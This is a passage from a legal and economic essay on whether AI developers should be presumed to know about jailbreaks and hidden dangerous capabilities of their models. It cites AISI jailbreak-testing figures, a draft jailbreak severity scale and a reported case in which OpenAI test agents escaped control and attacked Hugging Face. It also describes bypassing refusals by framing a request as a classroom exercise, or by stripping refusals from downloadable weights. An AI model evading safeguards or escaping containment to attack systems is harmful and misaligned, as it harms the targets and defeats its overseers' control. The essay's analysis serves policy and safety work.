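It is unclear whether officials ever formally demanded a model that nobody could jailbreak. A news report quoted by Willison mentions this as one option and adds that it may be impossible. A source familiar with the administration's thinking suggested that the solution might otherwise simply be an "attitude fix" by Anthropic.

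Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that the government first let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than a hundred American companies and federal agencies, then lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

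### What Anthropic knew, and when

On the day of release, Anthropic knew that people would find jailbreaks, but nothing in the public record suggests that it knew of Amazon's. It knew of that one by the evening of 12 June, when it wrote that it had reviewed a demonstration. From then on it had actual knowledge, so a claimant would not have needed a presumption.

The hours before that are disputed. If the 1 p.m. call contained no details, Anthropic learned little more from it than that somebody had found a jailbreak, which the company had been expecting. If officials had described the method that morning, Anthropic would have known enough to begin working on a fix. A court would therefore need to establish what the officials said as well as when they called.

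The charge of recklessness concerns Anthropic's response to a warning, so it doesn't depend on presuming that the company knew of the jailbreak at release. Recklessness requires a substantial and unjustified risk, and Anthropic's comparison with weaker models suggests that this jailbreak added little risk. Anthropic ran the comparison itself, but Moussouris' reading of the report supports it.

The threat of worse jailbreaks gave the government a better argument than the jailbreak itself. According to CyberScoop, Amazon's report convinced officials that jailbreaks giving access to much more dangerous skills were imminent. On that view, one minor jailbreak was evidence about jailbreaks in general. But Anthropic had already predicted more serious jailbreaks, and the same prediction applies to its competitors' models. If that prediction justified withdrawing Fable 5, it would justify withdrawing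 any model with comparable skills, however carefully the developer had tested it.

### How often testers find jailbreaks

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives the best evidence that such predictions are sound. The institute (AISI) had found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it tested. These jailbreaks let its testers extract forbidden answers almost as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

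Jailbreaks have become much harder to find for some models. AISI compared two leading systems, released six months apart, by asking for help with biological misuse. An expert broke the first in ten minutes, using a technique that was already public. The second took more than seven hours, about forty times as long, and required a new technique. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer.

In more recent tests, a few hours were still enough to find a universal jailbreak for hacking. AISI took six hours to develop one for GPT-5.5, and it worked on every malicious hacking request that OpenAI had supplied, according to The Decoder. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but AISI could not verify the final version. For the next model, GPT-5.6, OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. AISI still found universal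 jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing before the launch, some of them within hours, according to the security company Penligent's summary of OpenAI's safety report. OpenAI fixed those it was told about, and AISI expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

The effort required also varies between companies. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) says that the newest models from some providers take about thirty minutes to jailbreak, while others take about five hours. More capable models aren't reliably better protected. When AISI compared models' scores on a science test with their resistance to attack, differences in capability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in resistance. The work a company put into its defences seemed to matter much more. Safeguards on downloadable models are especially weak, because users can easily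 remove the trained refusals and switch off any classifiers.

These figures help in deciding what a developer should have known. If an expert can break a model in ten minutes with a published technique, the developer has constructive knowledge of the weakness, because any competent test would have revealed it. Seven hours is still only a working day for one expert, which a developer of a dangerous model can easily spare. But it would be unfair to treat the developer as having known of a jailbreak that a thousand hours of skilled testing failed to find.

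A thousand hours of testing without finding a universal jailbreak is good evidence of care, but a developer can't infer from it that nobody will find one later. Suppose that skilled testers find universal jailbreaks at a constant average rate. If that rate were one every 333 hours, they would still have a 5% chance of finding none in a thousand hours, since e^(−1000/333) is about 0.05. The test therefore rules out only higher rates with 95% confidence. A hundred equally skilled outsiders could put in another 333 hours in an afternoon.

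### How general the foresight must be

In negligence cases, courts usually ask whether the maker could have foreseen the type of harm, not the exact sequence of events. The classic British example is *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963). Post Office workers left an open manhole in an Edinburgh street, covered by a tent and surrounded by paraffin lamps. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, causing an explosion that burned him badly. Nobody could have expected the explosion, but the House of Lords held the workers' employer liable because burns from a lamp were a foreseeable danger.

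This approach makes the wording of a jailbreak mostly irrelevant. Suppose the criminal who attacked the hospital had got past trained refusals in Marlow's model by calling the break-in a classroom exercise. Marlow needn't have foreseen that story. It had installed the safeguard to prevent break-ins, so it foresaw that someone might attempt one, and it knew enough about jailbreaks in general to foresee that someone might succeed.

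Courts have to describe the harm at a sensible level of generality. Describing it as "misuse of AI" would make every harm foreseeable, while describing it as "an attack using these forty words" would make none foreseeable. The most useful description would specify the kind of harmful task and roughly how much the model helps with it. In the case about PCBs in building caulk, the court required that Monsanto could have foreseen a dangerous amount of contamination, not just some evaporation. Similarly, it should not be enough that Marlow foresaw people coaxing its model into answering a few forbidden questions about computer security.

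A company can foresee a type of harm without being careless about it. Every car maker foresees crashes, but a court still has to decide whether the maker should have built the car differently. For Marlow, the court would consider whether its safeguards, monitoring and response to reports were reasonable for a company that expected jailbreaks. Knowing that jailbreaks exist is enough to raise that question, so the hospital can bring an ordinary negligence claim without a presumption that Marlow knew of the classroom trick.

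Knowing about a particular jailbreak matters more for punishment and for rules that distinguish honest sellers from knowing ones. A company that knew that one sentence disabled its safeguards, and sold the model anyway, deserves much harsher treatment than one that knew only that safeguards are imperfect. A court that presumed this specific knowledge would treat the two companies alike.

### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

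After the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic proposed a scale for the severity of jailbreaks used for hacking, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Anthropic describes the draft, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, as running from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), with each level several times more serious than the one below. Four scores determine the level:

- capability gain, or how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have;
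- breadth, or how many kinds of target and attack it works for;
- ease of weaponization, or how little effort and skill it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack;
- discoverability, or how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is rated CJS-0 whatever its other scores. Otherwise, the total sets a minimum level, which assessors can raise if, for example, the developer can't fix the weakness soon.

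The scale is a draft by a company with an interest in how people judge its jailbreaks, so a court should not treat it as a legal standard. It still helps to organise the evidence, together with Anthropic's distinction between minor, narrow harmful and universal jailbreaks.

A minor jailbreak gets the model to do something that its safeguards block only as a precaution. Anthropic places Amazon's technique in this category. It gave a similar answer to another claim made shortly after the launch. According to Kovacs, the company found that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. A developer that knew every detail of such a jailbreak would probably not be liable for leaving it open, because it gives a criminal nothing useful. Presuming that the developer knew would therefore probably make no difference.

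A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one dangerous task. Suppose a prompt gets Marlow's model to write working ransomware, but only for one common brand of hospital records software. The type of harm is foreseeable, so the case depends on whether Marlow took reasonable care. If its staff never tested ransomware requests, and an hour of testing would have revealed the problem, they should have known. If they tested such requests thoroughly, and an outsider found the prompt after three months of specialist work, they probably could not have known. A presumption of knowledge changes the result most in the second case, where it is hardest to justify.

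A universal jailbreak unlocks nearly everything the safeguards are supposed to block. Given AISI's record, a developer can't reasonably treat one as a remote possibility, even if it can't know which prompt will work. A careful developer would therefore plan for some criminals having the model's full skills until it notices and fixes the problem. Releasing the model might still be reasonable if they could commit a few more frauds in that time, but if they could start a pandemic, a safeguard that withstands an expert for seven hours is not nearly enough. A claimant could use what the developer openly admits about jailbreaks to prove that releasing the model with such weak protection was a mistake.

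The severity of a jailbreak also depends on when someone assesses it. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to discover the flaw then would have been severe, if no other tool could have found it. The same jailbreak would be rated CJS-0 today, because every scanner detects the flaw. A court should therefore grade a jailbreak as of the date of the attack. If it graded as of the trial, it could underestimate the severity, because other models would by then have the same capability.

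Another weakness of measuring the gain against other models is that five developers whose safeguards have the same hole can each point to the other four and claim that their own jailbreak adds nothing. Comparing models is a reasonable way to decide which jailbreak to fix first, but a poor reason to excuse all five companies after an attack. A court should be more receptive to the argument if ordinary security tools that nobody thinks should be restricted could have provided the same help.

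### When a user's misuse excuses the developer

Marlow could also argue that the criminal caused the harm, since he chose the target, wrote the deceptive prompt and deliberately attacked the hospital. Courts sometimes hold that someone else's deliberate crime breaks the chain of causation, so the person who was careless earlier is not liable for the result. Lawyers call such a crime an intervening or superseding cause.

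The argument usually fails if the crime is exactly what the careless person should have guarded against. In the English case *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator working alone in a house went out to buy wallpaper and left the front door unlocked, although the owner had asked him to lock it. A thief walked in and stole jewellery. The decorator had to pay for the loss because the point of locking the door was to keep thieves out.

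An AI safeguard is much like that lock. Developers install safeguards because they expect some users to have bad intentions, so a developer that carelessly leaves one weak can hardly claim that misuse was unforeseeable. Its public statements about jailbreaks weaken that claim further.

The user's guilt doesn't have to reduce the developer's responsibility. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, makes a similar point about criminal law, proposing intent-based offences for users who knowingly bypass an AI system's guardrails and strict liability offences for developers whose systems cause public harm or systemic risks. The proposal also reflects what each of them knows. The user knows which prompt he typed and what he wanted from it, while the developer may know only that such prompts exist. That is a good reason to punish the user more severely, but the hospital may never find him,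 and a prison sentence would not restore its records.

Misuse is a better defence when the developer's carelessness contributed little to the crime. If an expert criminal wrote most of the attack and used a minor jailbreak to tidy up the code, the attack would probably have happened anyway. The defence is also better if the developer had strong safeguards and the attacker spent months defeating them, as a foreign intelligence service might, because the hospital would then struggle to show that the developer had been careless.

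Downloadable models are harder to judge. Stripping out a model's refusals is easy and well known, so the developer should have expected it before publishing the weights. That weakens the argument that a criminal who deliberately alters the model this way has committed a clear intervening act. If the model's skills are dangerous enough, publishing the weights with protection that anyone can remove may itself be careless.

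The defence becomes much weaker once the developer learns of a particular jailbreak. Suppose a researcher sends Marlow the classroom prompt, and Marlow confirms that it unlocks real attacks. The following month, a criminal uses it while the report is still unread in a manager's inbox. The criminal has then done what the researcher warned about. Marlow should not publish the prompt to warn its customers, since that would help other criminals, but it could block the technique, suspend suspicious accounts or restrict access until it has a fix. The hospital could use the researcher's email to prove that Marlow knew about the jailbreak.

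## How a presumption would change testing before release

If liability depended on actual knowledge, Marlow would have been better off without the researcher's email about the classroom prompt, and without any tests of its own that might have revealed problems. A company can't control what strangers send it, but it can choose how hard to test. A presumption of knowledge removes the incentive to test little, but whether developers then test well depends on what they gain by testing and whether they expect to pay for the harm they cause.

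### Why ignorance can pay

Wagner (1997), in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, argues that American law makes it rational for chemical manufacturers not to test their products. Courts expect a person who blames a chemical for a cancer to produce research showing that it can cause such a disease. The manufacturer is usually best placed to do that research, because it knows what the product contains and can often keep the formula secret. If it does none, the claimant rarely has a case, which Wagner calls "immunity for ignorance". If it does the research and finds a hazard, it has created the evidence that claimants lacked. Some states excuse a manufacturer whose testing was state of the art, but the claimant usually chooses where to sue, and a manufacturer whose testing falls slightly short loses the defence.

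Wagner's argument is mainly about proving causation, so it only partly fits AI. Outsiders can test a released model without the developer's help, and they often find new skills within weeks, so a developer can't keep those skills hidden from others by not testing for them. But a discovery after release doesn't prove what the developer knew at release, so not testing still protects the developer wherever liability depends on its state of mind. Taylor (1993) makes this argument about punitive damages in *Encouraging Product Safety Testing by Applying the Privilege of Self-Critical Analysis*. Claimants must prove that the manufacturer knew of the harm its product could do, so firms may avoid safety research to avoid learning of that harm.

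In theory, strict liability should work better. Viscusi explains in *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?* that if damages equal the harm, a company treats the harm as one of its own costs and has a reason to make its product safer. The same reasoning applies to finding out about risks. Shavell's *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992) showed that strict liability leads companies to gather as much information as is worthwhile for society, according to Bajtelsmit and Thistle's *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (2014). Under negligence, the result depends on the details of the rule, such as whether courts consider a company's decision to get informed as well as its precautions. Wagner objects that Shavell assumed victims could find the evidence and win without the company's research.

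### Testing under three rules

Suppose a developer is about to release a model that has a 10% chance of having a dangerous capability. If the model has it, someone will use it to cause $100 million worth of harm. A test costs $2 million and finds the capability, if it is there, 60% of the time. A $5 million fix then removes the danger completely. Assume for now that the test gives no false alarms, that every victim sues and that the developer can pay.

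Without the test, the expected harm is 10. With it, the developer has a 6% chance of finding the capability and paying for the fix, and a 4% chance of missing it. The expected cost to society is 2 + (0.06 × 5) + (0.04 × 100) = 6.3, so the developer ought to test. More generally, a test is worth running if it costs less than p × d × (H − f), where p is the chance that the capability exists, d is the chance that the test detects it if it does, H is the harm and f is the cost of the fix. Here that limit is 0.1 × 0.6 × 95 = 5.7.

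Under a rule based on actual knowledge, the developer pays only for a capability it knew about, so it pays nothing if it doesn't test. If it tests, it pays 2 for the test and an average of 0.3 for the fix, and nothing for a capability the test missed. Testing would save society 3.7 but cost the developer 2.3, so a developer that cared only about money wouldn't test.

Under an irrebuttable presumption, the developer pays for the harm regardless of what it knew. Its expected cost, which equals society's, is 10 without the test and 6.3 with it, so it tests. If reasonable testing can rebut the presumption, the developer's expected cost is still 10 without the test but falls to 2.3 with it, because the developer can use its testing records to avoid liability when the test misses something. The rebuttable presumption therefore gives it a stronger reason to run this test.

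A second test would cost another 1 and raise the detection rate from 60% to 90%. Running both tests would reduce the expected cost to society from 6.3 to 4.45. The table shows what the developer would expect to pay.

| Rule | No test | First test | Both tests | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual knowledge | 0 | 2.3 | 3.45 | No test |
| Irrebuttable presumption | 10 | 6.3 | 4.45 | Both tests |
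| Rebuttable presumption, if the court accepts the first test as reasonable | 10 | 2.3 | 3.45 | First test |
| Rebuttable presumption, if the court requires both | 10 | 6.3 | 3.45 | Both tests |

The irrebuttable presumption leads the developer to run the further test without being told to. Under a rebuttable presumption, the developer runs it only if the court requires it, because it otherwise has no reason to pay for a test that protects other people but not itself. An irrebuttable presumption therefore leaves the choice of tests to the developer, who usually knows most about them, instead of depending on judges to choose well, as a rebuttable presumption does.

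Judges could also demand too much testing. Bajtelsmit and Thistle report that Louis Kaplow and Shavell found a similar problem with negligence, where companies may gather too much information because meeting the standard frees them from all liability. In the example, a developer would pay up to 9.7 for a first test that excused it, though the test is worth only 5.7 to society. If courts insisted on a test costing 8, developers would run it, and society would be worse off than with no test.

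Ordinary negligence law would often have the same effect as a rebuttable presumption, since a developer that skipped an obvious test would be liable for carelessness. The two differ when a test is worth running but would probably have missed the capability. If the first test worked only 40% of the time, it would still be worth 3.8, nearly twice what it costs. But a claimant who had to prove that the test would more likely than not have revealed the capability would lose, so the developer could skip it without being liable. A presumption would remove that burden of proof and give the developer a reason to run the test, which is a good economic argument for having one.

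Courts have sometimes dealt with similar gaps in evidence without a presumption. Ramakrishnan cites *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), in which a ship's captain chose not to search for a crew member whom nobody had seen for more than five hours. No one could show that a search would have saved him, but the court still ordered the shipowner to pay full damages.

### Capabilities that no test could find

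If no existing test can detect the capability, a developer under an irrebuttable presumption pays an average of 10 whether it tests or not, and testing would add 2 to its costs. The presumption then insures victims at the developer's expense without improving the tests.

The cost could also prevent a useful release. Suppose the developer would earn 8 from the model, and users would gain another 30 that the developer couldn't capture through its prices. After subtracting the expected harm of 10, releasing the model would benefit society by 28. But the developer would lose 2, so it wouldn't release the model. If the total benefit were less than 10, society would be better off without the model.

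A rebuttable presumption creates a smaller problem here. A developer that can rebut it only by producing test records will spend 2 on tests that everyone knows are useless. The court could prevent this waste by letting the developer prove that no available method would have worked.

The best argument for an irrebuttable presumption is that research could raise detection rates that are now zero. A new test like the first one in the example would save the developer 3.7 on this model alone, giving it a reason to pay for the research. Under a rule that excuses undiscoverable capabilities, the new test would save the developer nothing, and courts would then expect the developer to use it. The New Jersey court made much the same argument about research in the asbestos case *Beshada*. But a published elicitation method also helps the developer's competitors, so no single company has a reason to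 spend what the method is worth to all of them. Wagner notes the same problem with chemical safety research.

*Should Products Liability Be Based on Hindsight?* (Ben-Shahar, 1997) examines how judging products by later knowledge affects manufacturers' incentives. *How Liability Distorts Incentives of Manufacturers to Recall Products* (Ben-Shahar, 2005) cites the published version of the 1997 paper among studies showing that liability for products that seemed safe at launch can make it harder to get safer products onto the market. The 2005 paper adds that a manufacturer who can't anticipate the type of defect can do little to avoid liability under a hindsight test. This matches the example with detection at zero, but it applies less well to a developer that could have found the capability with more effort.

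### Developers that won't pay for all the harm

The example assumed that the developer could pay 100, but a developer with only 30 can't lose more than 30. Under an irrebuttable presumption, it would expect to lose 3 without the first test and 3.5 with it, so it wouldn't test. Under a rebuttable presumption, testing would cost 2.3, so it would test. On these figures, a developer needs assets of about 38 to have a reason to run the first test under an irrebuttable presumption, but only 23 under a rebuttable one.

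Ramakrishnan makes the same point about much larger disasters. Suppose a developer worth less than $1 trillion can release a model in a way that has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, or in a more profitable way that has a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion. If it must pay however careful it was, either disaster would bankrupt it, so it has no financial reason to choose the safer release. If taking care can excuse it from paying, it has such a reason, and its lawyers can argue for better tests and safeguards on the ground that these might save the company.

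The sums are the same if the developer is rich but victims can trace only 30% of the harm to its model. Under an irrebuttable presumption, it would again pay 3 on average without testing and 3.5 with it. Harm is especially hard to trace with open weights, because someone who downloads them can run an attack without leaving any record, while a developer that runs its model on its own computers can keep logs of who used it and how. Ramakrishnan points out that this gives developers a reason to choose the riskier form of release. Under negligence, they must weigh that advantage against the chance that a court will find the release careless, but under strict liability they don't have to.

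A presumption of knowledge doesn't help a victim who can't show which model the attacker used. Wagner's proposal for chemicals comes closer to addressing this problem. If a manufacturer hasn't done minimal testing, the court would presume that its product caused the claimant's illness, as long as the claimant was exposed to the product and it could plausibly have caused the illness. The manufacturer could rebut this presumption. But the hospital in Marlow's case would still have to prove something like exposure, by showing that the criminal had used Marlow's model.

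Insurance can also weaken a developer's incentive to test. A developer that doesn't know whether its model is dangerous can buy insurance at a price that reflects the average risk. If it tests first, it learns whether its premium will be high or low, and it can't insure against a bad result it already has. Bajtelsmit and Thistle call this classification risk and show that it can make a cautious company prefer not to know its own risk, under both strict liability and negligence.

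Insurers could counteract this by charging less to developers that test. In the example, a fair premium would be 10 for an untested model and 4 for a tested one, which would restore the original incentive. This works only if the insurer can tell a good test from a bad one. If it can't, the developer may bear little of the cost of its lawsuits. Bajtelsmit and Thistle cite evidence that American doctors rarely pay malpractice claims out of their own pockets, and that outside company directors had to pay personally in only thirteen cases in twenty-five years. But insurers often raise premiums after a bad year, so some of the incentive remains.

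Small developers need separate treatment only if their models are less dangerous. If a model with few users had a 10% chance of causing harm of 10 instead of 100, the expected harm would be 1, and a test costing 2 wouldn't be worth running. But a small company can also publish a model as dangerous as a large company's. Testing matters most for such a model, yet an irrebuttable presumption would have the least effect on the small company's choices because it has less money to lose. Wagner suggests that chemical companies could share the cost of research. AI developers would still have to test each model, but they could share practice tasks and scaffolds.

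A rebuttable presumption also requires records that a court can evaluate. Suppose a cursory test costs 0.5 and finds the capability 5% of the time. If the court can't tell it from a serious test, the developer can protect itself for about 0.53 instead of 2.3. This could realistically happen, because published evaluations often omit the limits that testers placed on tokens, time and attempts. Wrongly rejecting good test records would do less damage. Even if courts rejected half of them, testing would cost the developer 4.3, compared with 10 for not testing.

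### Test results as evidence against the tester

A presumption makes knowledge irrelevant to ordinary compensation, but test results can still increase what a developer pays. Ramakrishnan notes that even under strict liability, evidence of fault can lead to punitive damages and larger awards for pain and suffering. Replacing negligence with strict liability would therefore only partly remove developers' fear of testing. It could also make evidence that a product causes harm more costly to its maker, because the maker could no longer defend itself by showing that it had been careful.

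Suppose that half the tests that miss the capability leave an ambiguous warning sign in the developer's files, and that a jury would award punitive damages for ignoring it. The developer then has a 2% chance of having to pay such an award. Under an irrebuttable presumption, the first test otherwise saves the developer 3.7, so it would no longer be worth running if the punitive award exceeded 185. An award of that size would bring the developer's total payment to nearly three times the harm, solely because it had run the test.

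Taylor proposes a legal privilege that would keep a company's critical analyses of its own products out of court when a claimant seeks punitive damages. This would encourage frank testing, but it could also hide the best evidence against the worst offenders. The boiler maker in *ABB v. Domtar* had internal memos about its failing welds for years and kept selling the boilers. A better rule would keep such documents available and reserve punitive damages for companies that found a clear danger and did nothing reasonable about it. A developer that found an ambiguous sign and investigated it should be able to use that record in its defence.

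Rules on publishing results involve a similar trade-off. In a 2012 article, A. Mitchell Polinsky and Shavell compared laws that require companies to disclose what they know about product risks with laws that let them stay silent. Mandatory disclosure gives customers more of what companies know, but companies may investigate risks less because they can no longer hide bad news. In their model, this effect disappears under strict liability, because a company pays for the harm whether or not its customers knew of the risk. A duty to disclose dangerous capabilities would therefore work better alongside a duty to test for them.

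Fear of lawsuits can also discourage testing and action after release. In a paper on recalls, Ben-Shahar argues that heavier liability may lead manufacturers to recall too few products, and too late. A recall prevents future harm, but earlier victims may also learn from it whom to sue. Suppose Marlow's model has already caused harm worth 30, and victims will trace only a third of it to the model unless Marlow withdraws it. Withdrawal would prevent another 10 of harm, but it would raise Marlow's bill for past harm from 10 to 30. Marlow would save money by leaving the model available. Further safety research is also less useful to a company that does not want to act on the results.

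Ben-Shahar gives the example of Baycol, Bayer's cholesterol drug. Its label already carried a warning, but nobody had sued over it before the recall. Within a year afterwards, claimants filed nearly 15,000 lawsuits. Presuming that Marlow knew everything from the first day would do nothing to remove this obstacle to withdrawing a product. Courts could reduce it by not treating a withdrawal as an admission that the original release was careless.

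### California's complaint against OpenAI

A current lawsuit shows how a company's own warnings can become evidence of what it knew. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, according to ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026). The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) concerns the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI models under test and relies on state laws against unfair competition and public nuisance.

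The state alleges that hundreds of agents took part in the attack, which lasted about two and a half days. It accuses OpenAI of testing "models it knew to be dangerous" in an environment with exploitable flaws, without the safeguards it puts on its public models. OpenAI allegedly ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped. OpenAI says it didn't learn that it had lost control of them until Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later.

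To show that the attack was foreseeable, California points out that OpenAI had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. The company had also assured the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments. OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

The public warnings are evidence that OpenAI knew such attacks were possible, but not that it knew of the particular weakness its agents used. Earlier losses of control would be much better evidence that it knew its containment was unreliable, though their weight depends on how many happened before July and how serious they were. No court has decided whether these allegations are true.

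Other developers could wrongly conclude from the case that they should publish no warnings and keep no count of their incidents. Doing so would give the state less to quote, but it would invite a different accusation. The California Attorney General also criticises OpenAI for failing to notice what its agents were doing and for refusing to give investigators full details.

California alleges that OpenAI actually knew of the danger, so its lawsuit doesn't test a presumption of knowledge. The lawsuit also concerns models that were still being tested, not a product on sale.

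The incident shows that testing can itself cause harm, which the worked example left out. If the first test had more than a 3.7% chance of causing a harm of 100, it would no longer be worth running. A rule that pushes developers to test harder should therefore also push them to contain their tests. Holding developers liable for careless containment does that without penalising them for testing.

### The limits of wilful blindness

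American law already treats wilful blindness as knowledge, but under *Global-Tech* a company is wilfully blind only if it thought the fact highly probable and took deliberate steps to avoid learning it. The developer in the example believes there is a 10% chance of a dangerous capability, which is too low to count as highly probable. It could therefore skip the test purely to protect itself from lawsuits without being wilfully blind.

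Suppose the developer first runs a quick check, which gives a positive result in 80% of models with the capability and 5% of models without it. A positive result raises the probability that the model has the capability from 10% to 64%. If managers then cancel the full test because they don't want to know, a court could well find them wilfully blind. Because the doctrine covers a developer that checks briefly and then stops, but not one that never checks, it could discourage developers from running the quick check.

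Proof is also difficult, because the claimant has to show what the managers believed and why they cancelled the test. A rebuttable presumption avoids both questions, because a developer with no serious test record loses regardless of its motives. *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* (Wagner, 2022) also argues that liability rules should require companies to investigate rigorously what they have chosen not to know, and that disclosing what they already know isn't enough.

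### Evidence from chemicals, implants and drugs

There is little direct evidence on whether liability increases or reduces testing. In 1997 Wagner found no study, statistical or based on court decisions, of how liability rules affect testing for slow-acting harms. The best available data come from a 1984 survey by the US National Research Council, which estimated how much safety information existed for different kinds of chemicals.

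The council found no toxicity information for about 80% of the 48,523 largely unregulated chemicals in commerce, compared with 25% of drugs and 38% of pesticides, which generally need testing and official approval before sale. Wagner reports a second set of figures from the same survey that makes drugs and pesticides look much better tested, but they are far ahead of unregulated chemicals in both sets. Makers of all three could face lawsuits, so the legal requirement to test is the most likely explanation for the difference.

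The council found no toxicity information for 78% of the chemicals that companies produced in quantities of at least a million pounds a year, compared with 76% of those they produced in smaller amounts. If the threat of liability encouraged testing, one would expect companies to have tested the big sellers more, because a widely sold chemical can injure more people and lead to more lawsuits.

These figures don't prove that liability discouraged testing, since we would expect the same figures if it had no effect. Companies also had simpler reasons not to test. By 1996, testing whether one chemical caused cancer cost $2 million to $4 million, and customers who assumed that products were safe wouldn't pay extra for a tested one. Wagner also describes a study of nine manufacturers by George Eads and Peter Reuter, who found that responsibility for safety was often so divided that managers could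 wrongly assume someone else had done the tests. Senior management's commitment had the greatest influence on how much safety research a company did.

The breast implant litigation shows that ignorance doesn't always protect a manufacturer. Two-thirds of the verdicts for claimants included punitive damages. In *Hopkins v. Dow Corning* (1994), a federal appeals court upheld $840,000 in compensation and $6.5 million in punitive damages, based partly on evidence that the company had rushed development and tested the implants inadequately. Wagner suspects that juries and judges sometimes bend the rules on causation to punish companies that chose not to test. But a company can't predict which juries will do this, and the punishment came long after the implants went on sale.

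Evidence from vaccines, however, suggests that heavy liability can discourage companies from developing useful products. Ramakrishnan quotes the legal scholar Nora Freeman Engstrom, who writes that vaccine research flourished and several new vaccines won approval after legislation shielded manufacturers from liability. This is weaker evidence about safety testing, because vaccine makers had to satisfy regulators whether or not patients could sue. The evidence from all these industries therefore supports compulsory testing more strongly than it supports relying on any liability rule alone.

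## Rules that could replace a general presumption

Compulsory testing has a better record than the fear of lawsuits, but a legislature can use both. It can attach legal consequences to how well a developer tested, which records it kept or how it responded to what it found, without presuming that the developer knew everything its model could do. Several American bills and two California laws already include some rules of this kind.

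### The Future of Life Institute's bill

The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, from July 2026, is a template bill for states. It would classify advanced AI models as products, even if customers only use them over the internet, and their developers as manufacturers. The bill covers models based on what they can do, including after fine-tuning, whether or not anyone has seen them do it. A model with an unelicited ability to disrupt critical infrastructure would therefore be covered from the day of its release.

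A developer could not defend itself by arguing that its model acted autonomously, unexpectedly or contrary to its design. Marlow, whose model went from four practice break-ins to thirty-one, could not use surprise as a defense. But the hospital would still have to prove that the model was defective under the state's existing product law, which often depends on whether the maker could have foreseen the risk.

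To decide whether a model was defective, the court would have to consider whether the developer's testing was reasonable in scope, rigour and independence. The bill lists tests for the capacity to cause death, serious injury, large-scale property damage or disruption of infrastructure. It also lists test attacks on the model by people with enough expertise, time and access, and separate tests in risky fields such as cybersecurity. A developer that kept up with the state of the art could still lose if its model fell short of these practices. Marlow's test, which allowed one attempt per task and no tools, would look poor by this standard.

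The bill also lists retesting, but only after someone makes the model more capable, fine-tunes it or changes how people can use it. It does not list the publication of a better scaffold as a reason to retest, although a court might consider that under another factor, monitoring after release.

The bill would require developers to warn of risks they "knew or should have known" about. This is ordinary constructive knowledge, so a developer would not have to warn of a danger that no reasonable test could have revealed. Developers would also have to keep their test results, logs and incident reports for at least six years after release. If a developer could not produce the relevant records, the court could draw an adverse inference, which means assuming that the missing records would have counted against the developer.

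The bill therefore stops short of a general presumption of knowledge. A developer that tested thoroughly and kept its records could still argue that nobody could have discovered the risk at the time. Courts would have to distinguish this argument from the often similar-sounding one that the bill forbids, that the model acted unexpectedly.

### The AI LEAD Act and two California laws

Senators Durbin and Hawley introduced the *AI LEAD Act* in September 2025, and it went to the Senate Judiciary Committee. PolicyRisk's page on the bill still lists it as introduced. The bill defines a product's design to include "unexpected skills or behaviors". A patient harmed by the attack could therefore argue that the skill at break-ins was part of Marlow's design, even though nobody at Marlow intended it.

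The patient would then have to prove that Marlow had designed the model carelessly and that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. The patient wouldn't have to prove there was such an alternative if the design was "manifestly unreasonable". Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* notes that the bill doesn't define this term. For a missing warning, the patient would have to prove that Marlow knew of the risk or should have foreseen it with the scientific knowledge of the time. Under a presumption of knowledge, Marlow would have the burden of proof on that point instead. The hospital might be unable to sue, because the bill counts financial injury as harm but lists only individuals, classes of individuals and attorneys general as those who may sue.

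A narrower California law, AB 316 (*Civil Code section 1714.46*), bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The governor had signed it by 13 October 2025 (Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm*, 2025), and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts.

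AB 316 would hardly affect Marlow, which can blame a human criminal instead of the model. The law expressly lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. The argument would move to what Marlow could have foreseen, as it has in California's lawsuit against OpenAI. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable".

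California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework that describes how they set danger thresholds, assess their models and use outside assessors. With each new model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, which contains these requirements, does not specify how hard a developer must try to elicit a capability. A developer could therefore run a weak test, describe it accurately and comply.

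One rule in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the whole act, does address what Marlow did wrong. A developer may not make a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances. Marlow believed that its model was low-risk, but four successes in fifty single attempts were weak grounds for saying so. However, the act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. The attack on one hospital would probably be too small. Any penalty would also go to the state, not the hospital.

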